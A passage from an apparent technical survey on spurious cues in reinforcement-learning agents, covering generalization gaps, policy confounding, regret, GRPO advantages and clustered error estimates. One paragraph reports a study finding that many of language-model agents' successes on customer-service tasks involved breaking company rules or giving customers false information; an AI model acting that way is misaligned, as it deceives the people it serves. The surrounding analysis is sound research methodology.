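Here s is the true state, such as the positions of the character and the obstacles, and θ identifies the level. The function f produces features that look the same in every level. The function g_θ produces features whose appearance depends on the level, such as the background, and h combines the two into one observation. Unlike the scuffs on the parcel robot's floor, g_θ(s) contains information about the state, so within a level it can indicate progress.

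The generalization gap of a policy π is its average return on the n training levels minus its average return over the whole population of levels:

gap = (1/n) Σᵢ R_θᵢ(π) − E_θ[R_θ(π)],

where R_θ(π) is the expected return in level θ. In practice, held-out levels provide an estimate of the second term. A policy whose actions never depend on g earns the same return in every level of this model, so its gap is zero. Any true gap must therefore come from g, although an estimate from a few held-out levels will also contain some noise.

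### Why a single level cannot settle the matter

Song and colleagues also study a linear problem that they can solve exactly. The state s is a list of n numbers, and an action a changes it to s + a. The cost is half the squared length of the new state, so the best action is a = −s.

The policy observes the state s only through f(s) = W_c s and g_θ(s) = W_θ s. W_c is the same in every level, while W_θ is random for each level and maps the state to a much longer vector of p numbers. Neither matrix loses information, because multiplying by its transpose recovers the state: W_cᵀ f(s) = s and W_θᵀ g_θ(s) = s.

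Now suppose there is only one training level, and consider the policy

a = −α W_cᵀ f(s) − (1 − α) W_θᵀ g_θ(s).

In training, the policy's action is −αs − (1 − α)s = −s for every α. The policy is therefore perfect in training whether it uses only the invariant features (α = 1), only the background (α = 0), or any mixture of the two.

In a new level, W_θᵀ is the wrong decoder for the background. If p is much larger than n, its output is close to zero on average, so the action is roughly −αs. A policy with α = ½ moves the state only about halfway to its target, and one with α = 0 barely moves it.

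Each extra training level rules out some of these policies, because the same weights must also give the right action with another background. With n = 10 and p = 1,000, each component of the action depends on 1,010 weights, and each level adds at most 10 equations for them to satisfy, so at least 101 levels are needed to leave α = 1 as the only solution.

Fewer levels can still help because gradient descent, if it starts from zero weights, ends at the solution with the smallest weights. One decoder for f works in all levels, while g needs a separate decoder for each, so using g requires more weight as levels are added. When the levels' background matrices are mutually orthogonal, the share on f after m levels is m/(m + 1). Song and colleagues' formula for the average cost on new levels then simplifies to n(1 + mn/p) / (2(m + 1)²).

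The table gives the results for n = 10 and p = 1,000. The training cost is zero in every row, and a policy that did nothing would have an average cost of 5.

| Training levels | Share on f, zero start | Cost on new levels, zero start | Cost on new levels, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.26 | 76.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.045 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.99 |

The last column assumes random starting weights with a variance of 1. Gradient descent never changes the parts of those weights that no training level uses, so they stay random and make the agent respond arbitrarily to unfamiliar backgrounds. Real networks usually start with much smaller weights, but the calculation shows that an agent can respond to scenery that was never correlated with reward.

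Deep networks can also score the same in training but differently in testing. Song and colleagues trained several image networks on 100 levels of the game CoinRun. Thirteen of them reached a training score of 10, but their test scores ranged from 3 to 6.5.

### The gap as a detector

We can measure the gap without labels or a guess about the cue, using only levels that the agent has not trained on. But the gap alone does not identify its cause. If the parcel robot succeeds in 98% of training episodes and 70% of episodes in new buildings, it may be following lamps, it may have memorised its training routes, or the new buildings may have harder corridors. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recounts earlier findings that agents readily memorise specific levels, and that random starting points and randomly repeated actions often fail to prevent this. *A Survey Analyzing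 Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds limited exploration as a possible cause, because it biases what an agent learns about the value of states.

The gap can also be zero when the agent depends entirely on a spurious cue. If every building in the population has a lamp over the door, the lamp looks the same in training and test levels, and it belongs to f in the model. Similarly, held-out levels from CoinRun's original generator would have had the coin at the right-hand end, so an agent that ran to the end would have scored well on them.

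*On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes intrinsic error, which resembles ordinary overfitting, from external error, which resembles the error from transferring a model to a different setting. Held-out levels from the same generator measure only intrinsic error. To detect a cue that all the levels share, researchers have to build levels without it, so they need some idea of what the cue might be.

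Even in levels that break the correlation, measuring return can fail to detect a cue that lowers it only slightly, such as the tag that made Yang and colleagues' agent run pointless web searches.

The choice of test population matters for language-model agents too. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning generalizes well to tasks of different difficulty within an environment, but less well to unseen environments. The weaker transfer coincided with changes in background knowledge and in the format of observations and actions. An agent could fail in an unseen environment because it relied on a spurious cue, or because it had never seen the new format.

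### How a routine creates the cue

Song and colleagues attributed the timer's usefulness to the game's determinism. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) later explained how the agent's own behavior contributes, using the example of a small grid in which the agent always starts from the same cell. Once the agent settles on a fixed sequence of actions, the time determines its location, so the policy can navigate by time alone. This is an example of policy confounding, because the time would be a poor guide to the agent's location if the agent moved at random.

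Suau and colleagues demonstrated a related failure in a T-shaped maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour. It can remember the signal, but it learns to take a different path for each colour, so its location soon reveals which signal it saw. They then added ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other. With PPO, the return in the icy maze rose early in training and then fell as the agent came to rely on a separate path for each colour, while the return in the original maze stayed high.

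To check the cause, they switched the colour in the agent's recorded observations and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the colour strongly influenced the agent's actions near the end of the maze. By 100,000 steps, it influenced them only at the start.

The spurious cue was the agent's location rather than irrelevant scenery, and the failure appeared in the same maze when the agent left its usual path. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, similarly argue that observational overfitting is a failure to generalize across the states of one environment, rather than across separate environments. A tester can therefore look for such cues by pushing an agent off its route in a familiar level, without generating new levels.

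More varied experience helped in some of Suau and colleagues' tests. DQN, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, did well in both mazes when it kept the last 100,000 steps, but got worse in the icy maze when it kept only 10,000. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the failure in the icy maze, but not in a corridor task where the agent had to fetch a key. These environments were all tiny, and the experiments don't show how common the problem is in realistic ones.

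In later work, Suau argues that the choice of training signal also matters. An action's advantage is its expected return minus the average expected return in that situation. Updates based on advantages give less weight to state-action pairs that the current policy produces often, which weakens the correlations that policy creates. In three simple environments, agents trained on advantages coped with unfamiliar paths, while agents trained on raw action values did not. But using advantages doesn't guarantee this result, since PPO normally uses them and still failed in the icy maze. Suau finds that batch size and the scaling of advantages also affect the outcome.

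### Why predicting return encourages these cues

An agent may also learn about the background because many algorithms train a network, alongside the policy, to predict the agent's future return, called the value. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from the Procgen game Ninja. Two levels start with the same situation against different backgrounds, and the best action in both is to move right. A trained agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50.

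The reward for finishing is 10, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the opening positions would be worth 7.9 and 6.1. A network has to use the background to predict both values correctly. If the same network also chooses the actions, the policy can come to depend on the background too.

Raileanu and Fergus trained agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels scored higher on unseen levels, but their value predictions were less accurate. In one Ninja level, the value predicted by the 200-level agent rose almost linearly with the step number, which suggests that the agent had memorised the level's length. The 10,000-level agent's predictions had no such linear trend.

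They then separated the two networks and trained the policy network to predict advantages instead of values. The average test score across Procgen was 162.3, on a scale where PPO scores 100. They also tried to remove progress cues by penalizing the policy network if another network could predict from its features which of two frames came first. That raised the score only to 163.7, with a standard deviation of about 6. Separating the networks and predicting advantages clearly helped, but there is only weak evidence that hiding the order of frames helped further.

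Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, confirmed part of this account and revised another. In Procgen, separating the policy and value networks reduced information about level identity in the policy's features by 20%, and the value network's features held 35% more of it than shared features did. But the policy's features contained 37% more information about value. Garcin and colleagues argue that value information harms generalization when it is specific to certain levels, and can help when it applies across them.

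They also prove a limit on the gap:

gap ≤ √(2D² · I(Z; L) / |L|).

I(Z; L) is the information that the policy's features Z give about which training level the agent is in, |L| is the number of training levels, and D/2 is an upper bound on the magnitude of any value. If returns lie between 0 and 10, then D is 20. With 200 levels, features that identify the level perfectly contain ln 200 ≈ 5.3 nats of information about it, so the gap can be at most 4.6. With 10,000 levels, the limit falls to 0.86.

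Estimating I(Z; L) requires only the policy and its trajectories from the training levels, so it can be done before any held-out test. A high value suggests overfitting, although even the best policy may need features that reveal something about the level. A policy with a low value can still follow a spurious cue, such as a lamp that stands over the door in every training level, because the lamp does not help to identify the level.

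## Choosing an outcome measure when there are no labels

Before a program can search for groups of bad episodes, someone has to define "bad". For an X-ray classifier, the labels determine this. For the parcel robot, a bad episode could be one where it fails to deliver the parcel, delivers it late, does worse than in other attempts at the same level, or does worse than the best possible robot would. With each definition, the search can find some cues and miss others.

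Eyuboglu and colleagues' definition of an underperforming slice needs only a small change. Let u be an episode, a level or a single step, and let M(u) be any measure of how well the agent did there. The policy underperforms on a slice if

E[M(u) | S = 1] < E[M(u) | S = 0] − ε,

where S again marks membership of the slice. If higher values of M are worse, the average inside the slice must instead exceed the average outside it by more than ε. Eyuboglu and colleagues set ε to 10 percentage points of accuracy when they trained models to test their method. Other measures need thresholds on their own scales.

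### Success and return

The simplest measure is success, where M is 1 for a successful episode and 0 for a failure. The condition then compares two success rates. The robot's displaced-lamp episodes easily meet it, with a success rate of 20% compared with 98%.

A gap in success rate could also flag levels with long corridors or levels where a wall completely blocks the door. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) uses such a gap to diagnose navigation agents. A language model proposes measurable features, and the method keeps a feature only if episodes with high and low values differ enough in success rate. This suits the paper's aim of generating useful training levels, but a long path to the target could pass this test as easily as a misplaced lamp. The features also include the agent's own behaviour, such as whether it ever reached the target room. An agent that never gets there will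 nearly always fail, so that feature would describe the failure without explaining it.

Success rates also don't show how the agent succeeded. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three language-model agents on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and found that 27–78% of reported successes involved a violation, such as breaking the company's rules or giving the customer false information. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents, so the exact figures deserve some caution. These violations need not come from spurious cues, but if a cue did cause one, the success rate would not reveal it.

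Return can detect a cue that only slows the agent down. Suppose the robot visits the lamp first and reaches the door after 40 steps instead of 15. With a final reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, its return falls from 0.86 to 0.67. However, a level whose shortest route takes 40 steps also gives 0.67, so a low return may be due to the layout rather than the cue.

### Comparing rollouts of the same task

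One way to remove the effect of difficulty is to compare each rollout with others of the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a training algorithm called GRPO that does this for language models. It samples a group of G answers to one question and gives them rewards r₁, …, r_G. The group-relative advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Suppose the robot succeeds in two of ten episodes in a level with a displaced lamp. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success has a normalized score of 2 and each failure has a score of −0.5. If the robot approached the lamp in all eight failures and in neither success, the slice "approached the lamp" averages −0.5 and the other episodes average 2. The level's difficulty can't explain this difference, because all ten episodes are from the same level.

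But advantages always average to zero within a group. The lamp's position is the same in all ten episodes of a level, so the level's average advantage is zero whether or not the lamp is displaced. A search that uses this measure would miss the slice responsible for most of the robot's failures. It can find only features that vary between rollouts of the same task, such as the route the robot took or the tool a language model called. GRPO with a single final reward also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it doesn't identify the step that went wrong.

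Groups in which every rollout has the same result contain no contrast. If the robot succeeds in 98% of episodes in every ordinary level, about 82% of its groups of ten will consist entirely of successes. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that dropping such groups also biases the success rate measured in the rest. For example, if the true success rate is 10% and each group has eight rollouts, the average success rate in the remaining groups is 17.6%. Comparisons of task difficulty should therefore include the uniform groups.

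Dividing by the standard deviation also weights tasks by their success rate, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes as a difficulty bias in training. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups, a small improvement on a task with success rate p receives weight 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01 or 0.99. In a slice search, rare failures on nearly mastered tasks could therefore dominate the average. Using rᵢ − mean(r) without the division avoids this weighting.

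### Expert actions and human gaze

Disagreement with an expert is the closest substitute for a label. The unit is a single step, and M is the loss ℓ(π(o), a*), which measures how far the policy's output is from the expert's action a*. A slice qualifies if

E[ℓ(π(o), a*) | S = 1] > E[ℓ(π(o), a*) | S = 0] + ε.

Measuring disagreement with the expert on the expert's own recordings can miss the cue. It missed the cue for Lee's drone, which matched its expert closely but then failed every mission. Asking the expert about the situations the agent gets into would help, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues consider this too expensive to do at every step. Disagreement can also be harmless, as when an expert passes a pillar on the left and the robot passes it on the right.

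Gaze is a different kind of evidence because it shows which parts of a scene the expert looked at. Banayeeanzade and colleagues assume in their analysis that changing a confounding feature, such as the brake light, does not change where the expert looks. They convert the gaze points from nearby frames into a mask g over the image and compare it with a map z of where the policy network's last image-processing layer is most active. Their training penalty is the squared difference ‖z − g‖², averaged over positions and frames.

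The same quantity could serve as an outcome measure. A slice would then be a set of steps where the network's activity differs unusually strongly from the expert's gaze. The evidence is indirect, because Banayeeanzade and colleagues used the penalty to improve policies, not to discover cues. They collected 1,160 minutes of play on 15 Atari games. The penalty improved scores over plain behavioural cloning by an average of 13.0% without a planted cue, and by 27.1% when the screen also displayed the previous action as a cue. Randomly masking objects, which does not use gaze, improved scores by 13.0% without the cue and 11.3% with it.

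The larger gain with the planted cue suggests that gaze helped the policies ignore it. But gaze had almost no effect in two of the 15 confounded games, and the paper acknowledges that experts sometimes look at distractions. It also says the method isn't designed for the copycat problem, where the cue is spread over time. For example, a driver watching the car ahead may be looking at the pixels that reveal the last action.

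### Errors in predicted value

If an agent was trained with a value network V, the network's prediction errors can serve as a measure. The error at one step is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ),

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the robot's value network has also learned to associate lamps with doors. As the robot approaches a displaced lamp, the predicted value might be 0.9, and then fall to 0.1 when there is no door. With no reward at that step, the error is 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.80. A slice of episodes that begin with too much optimism satisfies

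E[V(o₀) − R | S = 1] > E[V(o₀) − R | S = 0] + ε,

where R is the discounted return.

This measure can reveal a cue that misleads both the policy and the value network. But if the value network has learned that displaced lamps lead to failure, its predictions will be accurate and the slice will disappear, even though the robot still fails. Agents trained with GRPO don't have a value network, so this measure can't be used for them.

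How a score handles negative errors also matters. Positive value loss, a widely used score, combines the errors into an advantage estimate at each step, replaces negative estimates with zero and averages the result. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, point out that this favours situations where the agent does better than expected. A step where the robot does worse than expected at the lamp would add nothing to the score.

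Mead and colleagues instead propose a score that increases when the outcome is worse than the value network's highest estimate during the episode. An overoptimistic value network could then give impossible levels high scores, so they give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. This is reasonable when choosing training levels, but in a search for spurious cues it would also remove levels where the cue misleads the agent every time.

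### Regret

Regret is the difference between the best achievable return and the agent's return. For policy π in level ℓ, it is

G(π; ℓ) = max_π′ J(π′; ℓ) − J(π; ℓ),

where J is the expected return. The unit is now a level, and a slice qualifies if

E[G(π; ℓ) | S = 1] > E[G(π; ℓ) | S = 0] + ε.

If a wall blocks the door, no robot can succeed, so the regret is zero. If the door is reachable but the robot goes to the lamp, the regret is high.

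This makes regret useful for finding Abdel Sadek and colleagues' distinguishing levels, where following the proxy can conflict with the true goal. A skilled robot that follows the lamp has no regret when the lamp is over the door, and high regret only when the lamp is elsewhere. A less skilled robot may also have high regret in long corridors, so regret shows that the agent could do better, but not why it doesn't.

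Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this property in training. Their minimax approach trains a policy to make its largest regret over all levels as small as possible. In their basic setting the policy can identify the level, so an optimal policy has zero regret in every level. Any policy within ε of that optimum has regret of at most ε in each level, and so also on any mixture of levels, however rare the distinguishing levels were in training. Maximizing the worst return wouldn't give the same protection, because the worst levels may be ones where no policy can do well.

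Researchers trained agents on levels with high estimated regret. In most cases, this method selected distinguishing levels more often than random sampling did. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, whereas standard training needed about 10%.

The approach depends on the reward function being correct in the unusual levels where the proxy goal and the intended goal differ. If the function rewarded the robot for reaching a displaced lamp, following the lamp would produce no regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption, and also assume that training can include these levels once a person or program has found them. They do not assume that anyone knows the proxy goal beforehand.

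### Estimating the best possible return

A program can calculate the best route in a small maze, but in most environments the best return is unknown, and estimates of it can be poor. *Frontier Learning* (2026) uses a simple estimate of regret for language-model problems. If the model solves a problem at least once in n attempts, the estimate is 1 minus its success rate. Otherwise, the estimate is zero.

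The table shows several measures for four invented levels with ten episodes each, assuming that the observed success rate equals the true one. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and is highest when an agent succeeds half the time.

| Level | Success rate p | Average advantage | p(1 − p) | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp over door | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
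| Lamp elsewhere, robot sometimes succeeds | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lamp elsewhere, robot always fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Door blocked by a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate works when the robot sometimes succeeds, but it can't distinguish a perfectly misleading lamp from a blocked door. Having few rollouts makes this worse. If the robot's true success rate is 20% and it gets four attempts per level, it would fail all four in 41% of levels, and the estimated regret for those levels would be zero.

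Other agents can provide better evidence of what is achievable. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) searched for weaknesses in TiZero, an agent trained for 45 days to play simulated football. The search looked for starting positions from which any of 48 earlier versions of TiZero or three simple built-in bots did better against TiZero than TiZero did against a copy of itself. It found situations in which TiZero misjudged the offside rule or scored own goals.

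A reference agent only has to beat TiZero's result from one position to show that a better result was possible there, so it need not be good overall. But earlier versions of an agent may share its spurious cues, in which case comparing against them will show no regret. Agents trained on different levels would be more useful references. Samvelyan and colleagues averaged only four repetitions per estimate, in a game with a lot of randomness. A search that keeps the highest of many such estimates will favour lucky ones, so the selected positions should be re-evaluated with fresh rollouts.

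Value-based estimates have been less reliable. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two common ones on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task: positive value loss, and an estimate based on the difference between the highest return so far and the predicted value. Neither reliably identified levels that the agent could solve only sometimes, and both could give high scores to levels it had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network predicted poorly because the robot could see so little of each level. Where they could calculate true regret, training on it worked well.

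Abdel Sadek and colleagues had a similar problem in a game of keys and chests. They used the highest return seen so far as their estimate of the best return, but high returns rarely occurred by chance in the distinguishing levels, where chests were scarce. With this estimate, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training on random levels.

### Measuring decisions as well as results

Measuring an agent's decisions can reveal a cue that measuring its final results would miss. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with tagged questions, the web-index tag lowered accuracy on the grade-school problems of GSM8K by only 1.4 points, so the tagged questions would not qualify as a slice at a threshold of 10 points. If M instead records whether the agent searched the web, the difference is 39.2 points.

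Yang and colleagues also trained a control agent on the same questions without tags. The tag raised this agent's search rate by only 1.4 points, so most of the effect came from the association learned in training, not from the tag's ordinary meaning.

On the harder problems in DeepMath, the instruction to use answer tags lowered the accuracy of the agent trained with it from 57.4% to 48.8%. The control agent's accuracy also fell, from 56.4% to 51.2%, so the instruction itself seems to have caused much of the drop. On GSM8K, the agent trained with the instruction lost 11.8 points, while the control's accuracy did not drop. The trained agent's search rate rose by only 9.5 points, so even if every extra search had led to a wrong answer, searching could not explain the whole loss.

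Yang and colleagues then swapped the tags between the two kinds of training question to separate the effect of a tag's meaning from the effect of learning the task. For each condition, the table shows the largest increase in unsuitable tool calls that any tag caused.

| Training questions with the tag | Tag suggests search | Tag suggests code |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 39.2 points (searches) | 3.5 points (searches) |
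| Mathematics problems | 2.2 points (Python calls) | 5.2 points (Python calls) |

The 5.2-point figure probably doesn't reflect a learned shortcut, because the same tag raised Python calls by 4.1 points in an agent that had never seen it in training. A strong effect therefore appeared only when the tag suggested search and accompanied factual questions.

The training curves fit Yang and colleagues' explanation that a tag can only trigger a habit the agent has learned well. Validation accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics. Yang and colleagues call the deciding factor competence, but that may be the wrong word, because before training the model already solved 58.2% of the DeepMath test problems, compared with 25.4% of the factual ones. The factual questions stood out for how much the agent improved on them, which would make sense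 if a cue attaches to behaviour that training is strengthening.

The effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. When at least 80% of the questions with the answer-tag instruction were factual, the instruction raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 to 21.7 points. At 70% or below, the increase was at most 2.1 points. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a threshold, but they trained each agent only once, so its exact position is uncertain.

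Measuring decisions requires a way to recognise bad ones. Here the researchers knew that mathematics problems didn't need a web search. For training, they also had a language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every unnecessary call. The search rate on GSM8K problems with the web-index tag fell from 40.1% to 0.2%, and accuracy rose to 92.8%. The judge didn't need to know about the tag, so such judgments could help find cues that nobody suspects. But it is easy to judge that a sum doesn't need a web search, and a judge may be much less reliable when the right decision is open to dispute.

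### The limit of recorded trajectories

If a cue and the goal coincide in every recorded episode, no outcome measure can distinguish a policy that follows the cue from one that follows the goal. Suppose the lamp is over the door in every level in the log. One policy heads for the lamp and another heads for the door, and they choose each action with the same probability whenever the two are in the same place. The probability that policy π produces trajectory τ in level ℓ is

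P(τ | π, ℓ) = P(o₀ | ℓ) · Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · P(rₜ, oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, ℓ),

where hₜ is everything the agent has observed and done up to step t. The first and last terms depend only on the environment. The middle term is the same for both policies at every history that can occur in these levels. The whole product is therefore the same, and any log, however long, is equally probable under either policy.

An analysis that uses only the log must then give the same answers with the same probabilities for the lamp-follower and the door-follower. If it flags one with probability q, it flags the other with probability q. When the two policies are equally likely beforehand, the analysis is right with probability q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2. This limit applies to success, return and even exact regret. The recordings of the CoinRun agents had the same problem until researchers moved the coin.

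The limit may not apply if the log contains even a few exceptions, but it may contain none. If the lamp is displaced in one level in a thousand, a random sample of 500 levels has a 61% chance of missing every such level. The proof also applies only to the log. Two policies with identical trajectories may respond differently to an edited image, so access to the network, or to an environment where someone can move the lamp, can provide evidence missing from the log.

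## Weighing evidence from steps and episodes that are not independent

The parcel robot's log contains 500,000 steps but far fewer independent pieces of evidence. Neighbouring steps depend on one another, and so do episodes in the same level. During training, each version of the policy keeps most of the previous version's behaviour. The policy's actions also determine which states enter the log. Each kind of dependence can make an irrelevant feature look like a cue, and correcting for one may not correct for the others.

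### Neighbouring steps

Suppose an analyst suspects that one unit in the robot's network tracks the distance to the lamp. Correlating the unit's activation with that distance across steps can mislead, because both change slowly, and slowly changing series often correlate strongly by chance.

The clearest example is a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random change. Because the changes accumulate, the series makes a few long swings instead of many short ones. Two unrelated walks will have a strong positive correlation if both happen to rise for most of the record, and a strong negative one if one rises while the other falls. A longer record doesn't prevent this, because its swings are longer too. Yule called these "nonsense correlations" in 1926, as *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) recounts.

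Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, simulated 5,000 pairs of unrelated random walks with 2,000 steps each. In 39.7% of the pairs, the correlation was above 0.5 or below −0.5. Replacing the values with their ranks barely helped, as 36.8% of the rank correlations were still that large. A standard test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% gave false alarms for about 94% of the pairs, because its threshold for the rank correlation was ±0.044, while the correct threshold for these walks was about ±0.81. Shuffling the individual steps to find a better threshold also fails, because a shuffled series no longer drifts.

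Series that keep returning to an average behave better. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) notes that the correlations between unrelated series of this kind follow a normal distribution around zero. Even so, the steps contain less information than their number suggests. Suppose both series correlate 0.9 with their own previous values, and this correlation fades geometrically over time. A correlation calculated from 100 steps is then about as precise as one from

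100 × (1 − 0.9²) / (1 + 0.9²) ≈ 10

independent steps. This is the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the dependent ones.

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they search for neurons that track the value of an action. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated 20,000 neurons whose activity drifted at random and compared that activity with the values learned in an unrelated simulated task. The standard analysis classified 42% of them as value neurons, though just under 10% would be expected by chance. It detected the same share of simulated neurons that did track value. Doubling the number of blocks of trials did not reduce the false positives, and shuffling trials within blocks did not eliminate them.

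Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's remedy was to permute whole sessions. For the robot, the analyst keeps each series intact but pairs the activations from one episode with the lamp distances from another. Repeating this with many wrong pairings shows how large the correlation can get when neither series could have influenced the other. The analyst reports a link only if the true pairing gives a stronger correlation than, say, 95% of the wrong ones. In their simulations, this method reduced false findings to the expected 10% and still detected 29% of the real value neurons. In recordings from rats, it reduced the share of apparent value neurons from 32% to 3.6%.

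Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* that the test can be too strict. Their sessions had similar reward schedules, so the values in one session correlated with those in another. Value signals in several brain areas still passed the test. Robot episodes may have even more in common, because the distance to the door falls in nearly every successful one. A unit that tracks elapsed time would correlate with that distance almost as well in the wrong episode as in the right one, so episode permutation could miss a progress cue like the timer in Sonic.

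Episodes also differ in length, but session permutation needs records of equal length, as *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* explains. Cutting every episode to the length of the shortest would remove the end of the robot's failed episodes. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* instead rotates one series within its session, moving values from the end to the beginning. This preserves the series' slow changes and works at any length. But rotating a steady trend puts a sudden jump partway through it, so the method is less suitable for quantities that rise or fall throughout an episode.

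### Episodes in the same level

The robot succeeded in 50 of its 250 episodes with a displaced lamp, or 20%. Those episodes came from only 25 levels. If the episodes were independent, the standard error of the success rate (its typical sampling error) would be √(0.2 × 0.8 / 250), or 2.5 percentage points.

But some of these levels are easier than others, so the ten outcomes in a level tend to agree. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how strongly, as the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between levels. *GYROval* (2026) gives Kish's formula for the resulting loss of information, known as the design effect:

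design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of episodes per level. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 250 episodes are then worth only 250/5.5, or about 45, independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √5.5 to 5.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval widens from roughly 15–25% to 8–32%.

An intraclass correlation of 0.5 is realistic, at least for language-model agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each question. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents.

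They also show why it is better to add levels than episodes. For n levels with m episodes each, the variance of the average is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm),

where σ_b² is the variance between levels and σ_w² the variance within them. For the robot, both are 0.08. Running unlimited episodes in the same 25 levels would reduce the standard error only from 5.9 to 5.7 points. Running one episode in each of 250 levels would reduce it to 2.5. However, with one episode per level, nobody could estimate ρ or compare a success with a failure in the same level.

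Mustahsan and colleagues' recommended confidence interval nevertheless divides by the total number of runs, as if they were all independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against exactly this and recommends cluster-robust standard errors instead. For N episodes with scores s and overall average s̄, the formula is approximately

SE = (1/N) √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² ),

where c runs over levels and i over the episodes in a level. The formula adds up the deviations within a level before squaring them. If the episodes in a level tend to succeed or fail together, their deviations accumulate instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. This doesn't require every level to have the same number of episodes or the same correlation.

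The correction can be large. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, and 1.88 times the naive one on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages.

Cluster-robust standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. GYROval cites a minimum of about 50 clusters, and the robot has only 25 levels with a displaced lamp. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that intervals based on a normal approximation fail in small clustered samples, and favours a Bayesian model that gives each task its own success rate.

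The analyst can also resample whole levels by drawing 25 of the displaced-lamp levels at random, with repeats allowed, keeping all ten episodes of each, and recalculating the success rate. The spread of the success rates over thousands of such draws estimates the standard error. This estimate still depends on the 25 levels being a fair sample of what the generator can produce.

To test the gap between displaced-lamp levels and the rest, the analyst can shuffle the "displaced" labels among all 500 levels, again keeping each level's episodes together. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. Shuffling the labels among individual episodes would be wrong, because the lamp's position never varies within a level.

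The robot's 78-point gap is large enough to remain significant after any of these corrections, but a smaller gap can lose its significance. Suppose the robot succeeds in 88% of episodes in 25 levels with a red carpet, and in 94% elsewhere. If the episodes were independent, this gap would be 2.9 standard errors, which analysts would normally call significant. With the design effect of 5.5, it is only 1.2 standard errors, and gaps of that size often occur by chance.

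### Successive policies in a training run

Training logs mix episodes from many versions of a policy. The early versions fail often and the later ones succeed, so anything else that changes during training will also correlate with success. If the level generator switched from dim corridors to bright ones halfway through, dim corridors would predict failure across the whole log, even if the lighting made no difference. Resampling levels would not remove this correlation, but collecting fresh rollouts from a single frozen policy in both kinds of corridor would.

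Fresh rollouts also protect against choosing a policy because of a lucky score. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (2026) reports 25 training runs of robot policies, with eight evaluations in the second half of each run and 50 rollouts per evaluation. Success in the last four evaluations averaged only 1.7 percentage points higher than in the first four. The standard deviation of the scores was almost exactly the 4.4 points expected from sampling noise alone.

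With this much noise, the highest-scoring of eight equally good versions would appear about 6 points better than it is. An analyst who then looked for the cue that this version had stopped using would be trying to explain a difference that arose by chance.

Rollouts from a single policy describe only that policy, no matter how many there are. To show that a training method tends to produce policies that follow the lamp, researchers have to train several policies separately and count each training run as one observation.

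### The policy and the states it visits

After the robot follows the lamp into a dead end, its camera often shows a blank wall for dozens of steps, so someone searching for cues could easily conclude that blank walls cause the robot's failures. Collecting more episodes from the same policy would only make the estimate of this misleading correlation more precise, and clustering by level would not remove it.

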